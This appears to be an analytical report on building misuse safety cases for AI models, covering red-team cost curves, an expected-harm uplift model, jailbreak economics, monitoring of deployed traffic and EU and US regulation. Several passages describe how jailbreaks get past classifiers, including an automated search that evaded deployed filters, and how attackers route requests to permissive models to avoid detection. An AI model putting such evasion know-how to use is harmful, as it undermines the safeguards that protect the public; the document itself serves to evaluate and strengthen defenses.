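> Outside experts wrote a large list of harmful chemistry requests, and we drew 600 at random. Our filter flagged 588. We are 95% confident that it flags more than 96% of the requests on the list. We have proved that for every request it flags, it also blocks any version with up to 20 tokens added at the end. The proof does not cover requests that are reworded, translated or split across messages. We rely on red-team results for those.

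Since the proof takes the place of tests with added endings, the red team can spend its time on rewording, translation and split requests.

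## From the cost of an attack to the expected harm

A developer who has shown that a novice needs at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak still does not know whether the model is safe to release. Those 40 hours would stop someone who had set aside an evening, but they are only one working week for someone who plans to spend six months on an attack. The attacker's gain matters too. If a jailbreak raises the chance of collecting a $500,000 ransom by five percentage points, it is worth $25,000 to a criminal who cares only about money, so a $10,000 cost would not deter them.

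A safety case therefore has to consider the effort an attack takes along with how many people would make that effort, how much the assistant would help them, and how much damage they could do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that misuse thresholds should be based on expected harm, the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Clymer and colleagues had already described how a developer could calculate this from red-team results.

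### The claim tree

Their example covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. In plain words, the main claims are:

- The assistant does not raise the risk above the threshold.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
  - Its help along that route stays below the threshold.
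    - The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise.
    - The evaluations do not underestimate the risk, now or a month ahead.
      - The red-team test does not overstate the strength of the safeguards.
      - The developer has not overestimated how much time account bans cost an attacker.
      - The uplift model, which converts evasion time into harm, does not underestimate the current risk.
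      - It also does not underestimate the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
    - The estimated risk is below the threshold.
  - The safeguards stay in place.

The evidence that the red team is good enough is much stronger than the evidence for the uplift model. For the red team, the developer can point to its members' qualifications, pay and access to information. For the uplift model, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment", both for the assumptions and for the numbers that go into it, so the step from hours of effort to expected harm depends entirely on judgement.

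### From red-team hours to a cost curve

The red team works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. Red teamers may start with the easiest requests, which makes the test harder on the safeguards than real use, because a real attacker needs particular answers.

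Account bans and patching need special treatment in the test. Red teamers would spend most of their time opening new accounts if the developer kept banning them. The developer therefore tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks. Patching normally happens only once a day, and a red teamer with a new jailbreak could fulfil every request in an afternoon. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests, assuming that a novice can't use more than three answers a day.

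Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests. This gives an estimate of how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any given number of requests.

### The uplift model

The model compares expected harm without the assistant to expected harm with the safeguarded assistant. It uses the following quantities, in slightly simplified notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
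|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time t that attackers invest before they stop | Expert judgement |
| p₀(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after time t with no AI assistant | Expert judgement |
| p₁(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
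| Q | Requests per unit of time that a novice makes to the unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil r requests | Red-team test |
| p₂(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated |

Only one of the seven inputs, E(r), comes from testing the safeguards.

The expected harm without the assistant is

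R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the chance of success averaged over attackers with different amounts of patience. The paper's printed equation uses p₁, the success curve for the unprotected assistant, where it should use p₀, the curve for the case without AI. This is evidently a slip, since the paper defines a curve for that case and the equation is meant to describe it. Taken literally, the equation would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unprotected one, and almost any safeguard would appear to make the world safer than having no AI at all.

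The expected harm with the safeguarded assistant has the same form:

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt.

The uplift is R₂ − R₀. To get p₂, the model assumes that safeguards cost attackers time and change nothing else:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q of the attacker's time. Safeguards add E(r) to the time the attacker needs for the same chance of success.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind these equations. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

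1. Novices succeed only if they invest at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
6. They aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

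### One-off and recurring costs

Suppose a user could make five requests a week without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds 0.2 weeks to each request. Each request then takes 0.4 weeks, so 25 requests take ten weeks instead of five. The safeguards have doubled the time that every stage of the attack takes.

Suppose instead that the user can find a universal jailbreak in four weeks and then make requests freely. Ten weeks of effort achieve what six would have achieved without safeguards, and 30 weeks achieve what 26 would have.

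| Time invested | Equivalent time without safeguards: recurring cost | Equivalent time without safeguards: one-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 30 weeks | 15 weeks | 26 weeks |

The two costs are equally effective against someone who invests eight weeks. The one-off cost is better at stopping people who would give up sooner, but it barely slows a patient attacker, who can spread it over months of work. A developer who reports only "four weeks to a universal jailbreak" has described good protection against casual misuse but weak protection against the people most likely to succeed. Patching and account bans are valuable because they can force the attacker to find another jailbreak or open another account, which turns a one-off cost into a recurring one.

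To calculate the expected harm, suppose there are ten attempts a year and each successful one kills 1,000 people. Eight in ten attackers stop after ten weeks of work, and the other two stop after 30. Each week adds 0.02 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without AI, and 0.1 points with the unprotected assistant.

| Scenario | Average chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
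|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.28% | 28 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1.4% | 140 | 112 |
| Recurring cost | 0.7% | 70 | 42 |
| One-off cost | 1.0% | 100 | 72 |

The one-off cost prevents much less harm than the recurring one, although it looked slightly better at six weeks. The two patient attackers cause more than half of the remaining deaths in the last row.

The equations can also overstate the benefit of the safeguards. Under the model, an attacker who spends four weeks on the jailbreak and then gives up has no chance of success. Without any AI, the same four weeks would have given a 0.08% chance. The assistant appears to reduce the risk because, under the fifth assumption, the attacker keeps working on the jailbreak when a sensible one would stop using the assistant. A developer should not let p₂ fall below p₀.

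### Jailbreaks that someone else has found

If someone posted a universal jailbreak online, later attackers could skip the four-week search. In the example, this would raise expected deaths from 100 a year to 140, the figure without safeguards. If there were a 30% chance that such a jailbreak was available all year, expected deaths would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 140 = 112 a year.

Red teamers who work separately can't measure that chance, because it depends on everyone who looks for jailbreaks, including hobbyists who mean no harm. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, and to search social media and black markets as an attacker would. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, to see how quickly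 the developer would have to respond, but they assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. This may be too optimistic, because an easy method could attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

### Attackers who switch to a weaker model

An attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another's. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" for a model that will help them, and the differences they found between companies make this a realistic concern. Competitors' assistants also complicate the baseline, because they would still be available if the developer's assistant were not.

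Suppose a rival offers a slightly weaker model with no safeguards, and each week of work with it adds 0.08 percentage points to the chance of success. The rival's model alone would lead to 112 expected deaths a year. If the developer released its own model without safeguards, attackers would switch to it, raising expected deaths to 140 a year. With the recurring cost in place, they would all use the rival's model instead, so the developer's model would add no deaths. The safeguards therefore look perfect against this baseline, even though they prevent only 28 deaths a year, compared with 70 if the rival did not exist.

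Both figures are correct, so developers have to state which baseline their safety case uses. Companies could also use the choice of baseline to avoid responsibility. If two companies released identical models without safeguards, each could truthfully say that its model added nothing to the risk, although the two models together would raise expected deaths from 28 to 140. Regulators who want to limit the total risk should therefore also ask for a comparison against a no-AI baseline.

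### Harms that need few requests

If each request takes an extra 0.2 weeks, a project that needs 100 answers takes 20 weeks longer, but one that needs three takes less than a week longer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. These harms may also happen too quickly for the developer to respond, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

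Some kinds of harm, such as cybercrime, can be caused in many ways. The test requests can cover only some of them, and attackers will look for the ones with the weakest protection. The paper suggests testing requests that are especially easy to get answered or are close to harmless uses. If the red team fails on those, it would probably fail on the others too. The developer still needs evidence that the chosen requests really are the easiest.

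### Whether jailbroken models keep their abilities

In the model, an answer obtained through a jailbreak is assumed to be as good as one from the unprotected assistant. If jailbreaks made the assistant less capable, attackers would gain less than the model predicts, and a developer might want to count the difference in its safety case. Earlier research had found large losses in capability with some attacks.

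Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers. They gave five Claude models multiple-choice questions from five science tests, four of them on biology, with and without each jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when given the most time to think. It still did better under a typical jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Attackers may therefore gain more from jailbreaking a strong model than from switching to a weaker one that helps freely.

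The average also obscures the attack that matters most. An automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2% and got 92–100% of a set of 25 harmful prompts past the deployed classifiers, depending on the model. One run of the search produced 135 working variants. The attacker only has to run the search once and can then reuse the results.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of capability in their safety cases. The evidence supports that advice, but it does not show that the loss is always small. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, all the models came from one company, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat current classifiers. The loss was larger on tasks that required more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test of longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. A developer could count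 such a loss in a safety case only after measuring it for the particular model, task and jailbreak, and even then an attacker might find a better jailbreak.

### Trials of how much AI helps people

Uplift trials measure the gap between p₀ and p₁ by giving some people access to AI and comparing them with others who have only ordinary tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model parts of producing a virus. The AI models ran without safety classifiers.

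Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the share of people who reached a given step was higher in that group for 21 of the 22 steps monitored. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

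So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect on the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have found a significant difference only 36% of the time. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend deciding in advance how large an effect would be worrying and then testing whether the data rule it out. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. The pooled estimate rules that out for a typical task, but it does not rule out a twofold increase, which might worry some developers.

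Trials on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. These findings are compatible with the previous result, because answering questions about biology is much easier than doing the work by hand. But a developer who used 4.16 as the ratio of p₁ to p₀ would treat accuracy on a test as if it were success in causing harm.

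The laboratory trial is closer to what the uplift model needs, but it supplies only one point on each curve, at 156 hours of work. It also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, so a developer with a much stronger model can't use it to show that its own p₁ is low.

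### How good expert judgement is

The trial also provided a rare chance to check experts' predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people who predicted the results before seeing them. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
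|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their median prediction for the AI group was almost eight times too high. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. Still, a developer who relied on virologists for p₀ and p₁ would have been far off on both. The error would have been on the cautious side this time, but it might not be next time. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted a success rate of only 7% with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial. Parry and colleagues note that AI has been outpacing most forecasts on benchmarks, so this could be an overcorrection.

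Other inputs are even harder to check. The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. This fivefold increase is also a judgement about events with no direct precedent.

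### Is an uncertain model better than none?

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Without a model, a developer still has to decide whether 40 hours is enough, and the guesses behind that decision stay hidden. With one, reviewers can see which guesses matter and where they disagree. However, the output may mostly reflect those guesses, while its decimal places make it look like a measurement.

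Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Without advanced AI help, the estimate was 2,000, with a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000. With AI that could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, it rose to 14,000, with an interval from about 1,200 to 305,000. Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate came from two things that a test of safeguards cannot measure: how many trained biologists would ever want to carry out such an attack, and how bad the worst epidemics could be.

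The 2,000 is the median of the simulated results, but a threshold based on expected harm requires the average. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, an interval this wide implies an average about four times the median. A developer could therefore pass or fail the same threshold depending on which figure it reported.

Eleven reviewers gave estimates similar to Righetti's, with similarly wide intervals. They had read a draft explaining the author's reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

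The second model, from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine cyberattack scenarios. For each, the researchers multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better evidence about any one of them would leave most of it. The researchers found little public data on failed attacks or on how criminals operate. Human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts supplied them for all nine. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the language models gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but published them so that experts could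 see where they disagree.

Both models also give reason to doubt that the number of attempts is fixed. Murray and colleagues estimate that AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success, and the damage. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if about 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work, and below 33,000 if one in a million of them wanted to try, when each condition holds alone. If both were true, the figure would exceed 100,000. A model that lets AI improve attackers' skills but keeps their number fixed would leave out this combined effect.

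The objection is strongest against absolute claims, such as "our assistant adds fewer than 50 expected deaths a year". Relative claims are less vulnerable to it, because a and D appear in both R₂ and the expected harm from the unprotected assistant, so they cancel in the ratio. In the worked example, the recurring cost halves the harm whether there are ten attempts a year or 1,000. The one-off cost leaves 71% of the harm if a fifth of attackers are patient and 80% if half are, so that claim still depends on a guess about how many are patient. Both claims also assume that attackers have no rival model to switch to.

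AISI stresses that this kind of safety case is only one option, and that society can also make attacks less damaging, for example by hardening critical infrastructure. The uplift model can represent these measures as a lower D or a lower chance of success, so a developer can compare them with better safeguards even if the total is uncertain.

A developer who needs an absolute claim can work backward from the threshold and report how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. With the recurring cost, each attempt adds 4.2 expected deaths. If the threshold is 50 deaths a year, the case holds at ten attempts a year and fails at twelve. Nobody can estimate the number of attempts that precisely, and reviewers can see this even if they disagree about the number.

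## Evidence from deployed systems

Once a model is in public use, its developer can observe which models real attackers choose, how they get around bans and sometimes what they achieve, instead of asking experts to imagine these things. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for covert campaigns. OpenAI traced posts to social media and found that most had attracted little or no visible engagement. A test of the model would have shown only that ChatGPT wrote the posts, not how much engagement they attracted.

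Deploying a system also shows whether its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Red-team results for the classifiers did not apply to any of that traffic.

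The main obstacle to using evidence from deployed systems is that developers count the misuse they detect, but a safety case depends on how much they miss. If detected cases fall by half, there may be fewer attackers, or attackers may have learned to avoid detection.

### What a flag rate measures

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version of Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. The researchers treat this rate as a burden on ordinary users and want it to be low. It doesn't measure what share of queries were harmful or how many harmful ones got through.

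Two invented months with ten million exchanges each show the problem.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 4,960 | 4,960 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 10 | 960 |

Flag rates do not track robustness either. Of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, the oldest flagged the most traffic (0.073%), yet it had the highest rate of serious vulnerabilities found by red teamers. The production system had the lowest vulnerability rate, but it flagged more traffic than the two-stage system before it (0.050% against 0.036%). A developer can also change any classifier's flag rate by moving its threshold.

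### Auditing unflagged traffic

The most direct way to estimate misses is to read a random sample of the traffic that the classifiers let through. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged exchanges from the first month and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 unflagged exchanges could be harmful, or about 10,000 of the month's roughly 10 million. The classifiers caught 40, so the audit result is consistent with their catching 80% of misuse or less than 1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten harmful exchanges got through, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million exchanges and find nothing harmful.

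Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. If there are 50,000 of these and two of the 1,000 that reviewers read are harmful, the classifiers probably missed about 100 in that group (95% interval 12 to 360). This works for users who don't try to hide, but a good jailbreak gets a low score, so its exchanges will be among the millions that reviewers hardly sampled.

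Reviewers also have to recognise misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that used Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps, at a rate of about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. A reviewer would need to look at whole accounts, or groups of accounts, to notice it.

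Some traffic cannot be audited because the developer has agreed not to keep it. One platform in the same report used such an arrangement to hide virologists' requests. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A developer can use this method, called capture-recapture, with two ways of detecting misuse. Suppose its classifiers find 60 accounts that are misusing the model. Investigators working separately find 40, of which the classifiers had already found 24. The classifiers therefore caught 60% of the accounts that the investigators found. If they catch the same share of all such accounts, the total is

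(60 × 40) / 24 = 100.

The two methods found 76 different accounts between them, so they missed about 24.

This estimate assumes that the accounts one method finds are no easier than others for the second method to find. Suppose another 400 accounts use a technique that neither method can detect. The counts of 60, 40 and 24 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 100, but the true total is 500. The estimate is also too low when some accounts are harder, but not impossible, for both methods to detect.

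Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated with each other than with those of a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity. Pairing a classifier with a probe is therefore better than pairing two classifiers, but the researchers trained the classifier and the probe for the same task on the same kind of data, so they are still not independent. In the production system, the classifier runs only on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags. It could serve as a second detector only if the developer also ran it on traffic that the probe had cleared.

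The estimate is also unstable when misuse is rare, as it would be for a developer worried about a handful of would-be terrorists. If one method finds three accounts and the other finds two, the estimated total is three if they share two accounts and six if they share only one. If they share none, the formula divides by zero.

Reports from outside the company make a better second detector, because outsiders see different evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Developers could publish the share of such leads that concerned accounts they had already found. This would work better for scams than for weapons, because scam victims can complain early. Reports from the model's users help even less with weapons, because someone who wanted the dangerous answer will not report it.

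### What the companies publish

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they cannot show how common misuse is. Its figures for banned accounts are much broader. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the next six months (Anthropic's August 2025 update), and 1.45 million in the six months after that (Anthropic, 2026). The number of bans fell by more than a third and then doubled, but misuse may not have followed the same pattern, because Anthropic can also ban people for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries.

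Each of these published figures lacks something that a reader would need to estimate risk.

| Published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 1.45 million accounts banned in six months | The total number of accounts, and the reasons for the bans |
| Anthropic: 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse in a year | The cyber bans left out because there was too little detail |
| Anthropic: about 35 research efforts linked to adversarial states, found in 30 days of activity | How much activity it searched, and how many efforts the search would miss |
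| OpenAI: over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 | The number of accounts in each, and how many networks it failed to find |

The 832 accounts come from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic sees this as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but the rise could also reflect Anthropic getting better at finding or documenting serious cases. The count of 40 networks, from OpenAI (2025), similarly depends on how hard OpenAI looked.

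Neither company's 2026 misuse report gives a typical time to detection. Anthropic gives the length of some operations. A political hacker worked for a month using stolen access keys, and a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic does not say how long these went on before it detected them. An average would be misleading because it would leave out operations that nobody has found. If a developer finds five operations after ten days each and a sixth runs undetected for a year, the published average is ten days.

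Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos models, and in that case a competitor copied a model's abilities. This is some evidence that Fable's stronger safeguards work. Anthropic also says its classifiers forced the bird flu researcher to use its weakest models. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the reporting period, and the finding covers only detected cases.

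Attackers can also send their most suspicious requests to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. The virologists' platform in Anthropic's report automatically sent a request to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse it. Anthropic would therefore see fewer suspicious requests, even though the research continued.

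### Finding and fixing failures

Developers expect some safeguards to fail, so they also argue that they can respond before much harm is done. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that the company relies on monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks quickly.

Continued red teaming can find some failures before attackers do, and it has become much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system matched or beat the best bug bounty submission in all 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on three generations of its biological classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. A developer with such a system could retest its safeguards after every patch. The result also weakens claims based on bounties, since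 the best human submission was evidently not the best attack available.

Patches need testing too, but a developer whose red team rarely finds a jailbreak gets few chances to see how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak the team finds and giving them to different red teamers. Each variation then separately tests how much an attacker could still do once patching begins.

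The export controls on Fable 5 give an example of response times. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June 2026 the controls barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic announced a new classifier 18 days later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

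The episode shows that a company can cut off access almost immediately and fix one known technique within a month, but not how quickly Anthropic would notice an unreported jailbreak. Anthropic objected to the suspension, arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. It had grounds to object, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Still, a safety case that relies on withdrawing the model as a last resort should specify who will decide and what evidence they will require.

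### The one-month response period

Clymer and colleagues call their developer's one-month deadline for correcting a dangerous deployment arbitrary, and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough:

1. Attackers start their projects at random times. Their chances of success grow slowly, as the uplift model predicts for the safeguarded assistant.
2. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone.
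3. From then on, attackers keep the progress they have made and continue as if the assistant had no safeguards.
4. The developer repeats this many times and records how the expected harm per year changes.

In their example, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. If a fix takes one month, the developer has two months to notice the problem.

The three-month margin depends on how long attacks take and how patient the attackers are. Suppose an attack needs 20 weeks of work with an unprotected assistant, safeguards double this to 40, and every attacker gives up after 30. Nobody succeeds while the safeguards hold. When they fail, someone who has worked for 20 weeks is halfway through and needs ten more, finishing just before giving up. Nobody can finish sooner, so the developer has ten weeks to respond. If attackers give up after 39 weeks instead, someone who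 has worked for 38 needs only one more, and the margin shrinks to a week.

There may be no margin. In the worked example for the uplift model, each week of work adds the same amount to an attacker's chance of success. Under that assumption, the risk would jump on the day the safeguards failed.

The simulation holds the timing of attempts fixed as well as their number, although a public jailbreak might prompt existing attackers to hurry. A patch also can't take back answers that attackers have already saved, so someone who collected everything they needed in one afternoon could keep working from their notes. The uplift model leaves this out by assuming that attackers gain little from extra answers on any one day.

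Some attacks take far less than a month. Anthropic's September report describes a breach of a software company that took hours from first access to bulk data theft. In another breach, the attacker went from one stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Only safeguards that block requests as they arrive could stop attacks like these. Bans may not keep users out for long. Anthropic banned the operator of the virologists' platform in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

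### A quiet record

If a model has been available for a year and nobody has used it to cause a catastrophe, the developer has learned very little about that risk. Suppose weak safeguards would allow a 2% chance of catastrophe per year and strong ones 0.02%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 98% with weak safeguards and 99.98% with strong ones. After such a year, someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower their probability of weak safeguards from 50% to 49.5%. Ruling out the 2% rate at 95% confidence would take about 150 years without a catastrophe.

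No model will be in use for that long. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 within about two months, and the lack of known incidents with one version is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Attackers may also need months to complete an attack they began with the current model's help, so the harm might not have happened yet.

Smaller failures are more common and therefore more informative. If a developer finds five accounts that obtained detailed help with a weapon, it knows that its safeguards can fail, and it can study how they failed. If it finds none, that is reassuring only if its monitoring would have caught such accounts. The developer can check this by having red teamers attack the live service without warning the monitoring team. If the monitoring team catches 45 of the red teamers' 60 accounts, it detects about 75% of that kind of misuse, but perhaps much less of the misuse that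 relies on methods the red teamers don't know.

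## What laws and company filings ask for and say

Laws now require developers of the most advanced models to explain how they keep the risk of misuse acceptable. The main ones are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum cost of attack. The EU's rules require developers to justify their judgement that the risk is acceptable, while the two state laws require little more than a description of how they manage it.

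### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with large cyberattacks. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code covers misuse in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted.

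The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. It does not specify how robust they must be. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually measurable tiers of capability, and explains why they are strict enough. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

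The chapter is much more demanding about the explanation. By the time a company releases a model, it must normally send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
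- a comparison of the risk with safeguards and the risk from the model's full abilities;
- all relevant test results, how the company scored them, and what access and resources the testers had;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

This is close to a misuse safety case. The second item is especially useful because it makes a company state in advance what would invalidate its claim, such as a new class of attack. The random samples let the AI Office check the grader, but five is very few. A grader that misjudges one response in ten will still judge all five correctly 59% of the time.

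The chapter also requires rigorous testing. Its examples of good practice include large enough samples, adequate statistical power, and reporting how often human graders agree. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but that time covers design and analysis as well as the attacks.

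The chapter uses numbers to describe the attackers who might try to steal a model. Companies must protect their models from theft by outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The chapter has no such description for jailbreaks, so one company could test its safeguards against a novice with a weekend and another against experts with a month, and both could argue that they had matched the relevant attackers.

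### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request information, test a model itself, require stronger safeguards, fine the company, or have the model withdrawn. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and that the AI Office will usually try technical discussions with them first.

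Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, as it stood in late July 2026, a company can face a fine for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" even if it was only negligent. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer in an earlier example described ten failed campaigns as "5,000 attempts without a success". If it gave the Commission that figure without mentioning the campaigns, it could be liable even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone.

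This provision appears to cover information that the Commission has requested. A misleading sentence in a public system card would probably fall outside it, but the Commission could ask the company for the evidence for that sentence. A misleading Model Report might also breach the underlying duty to assess and reduce risk, which carries the same maximum fine.

### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a framework that describes how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which can be part of a system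 card. The law does not require companies to give a number or argue that the risk is acceptable.

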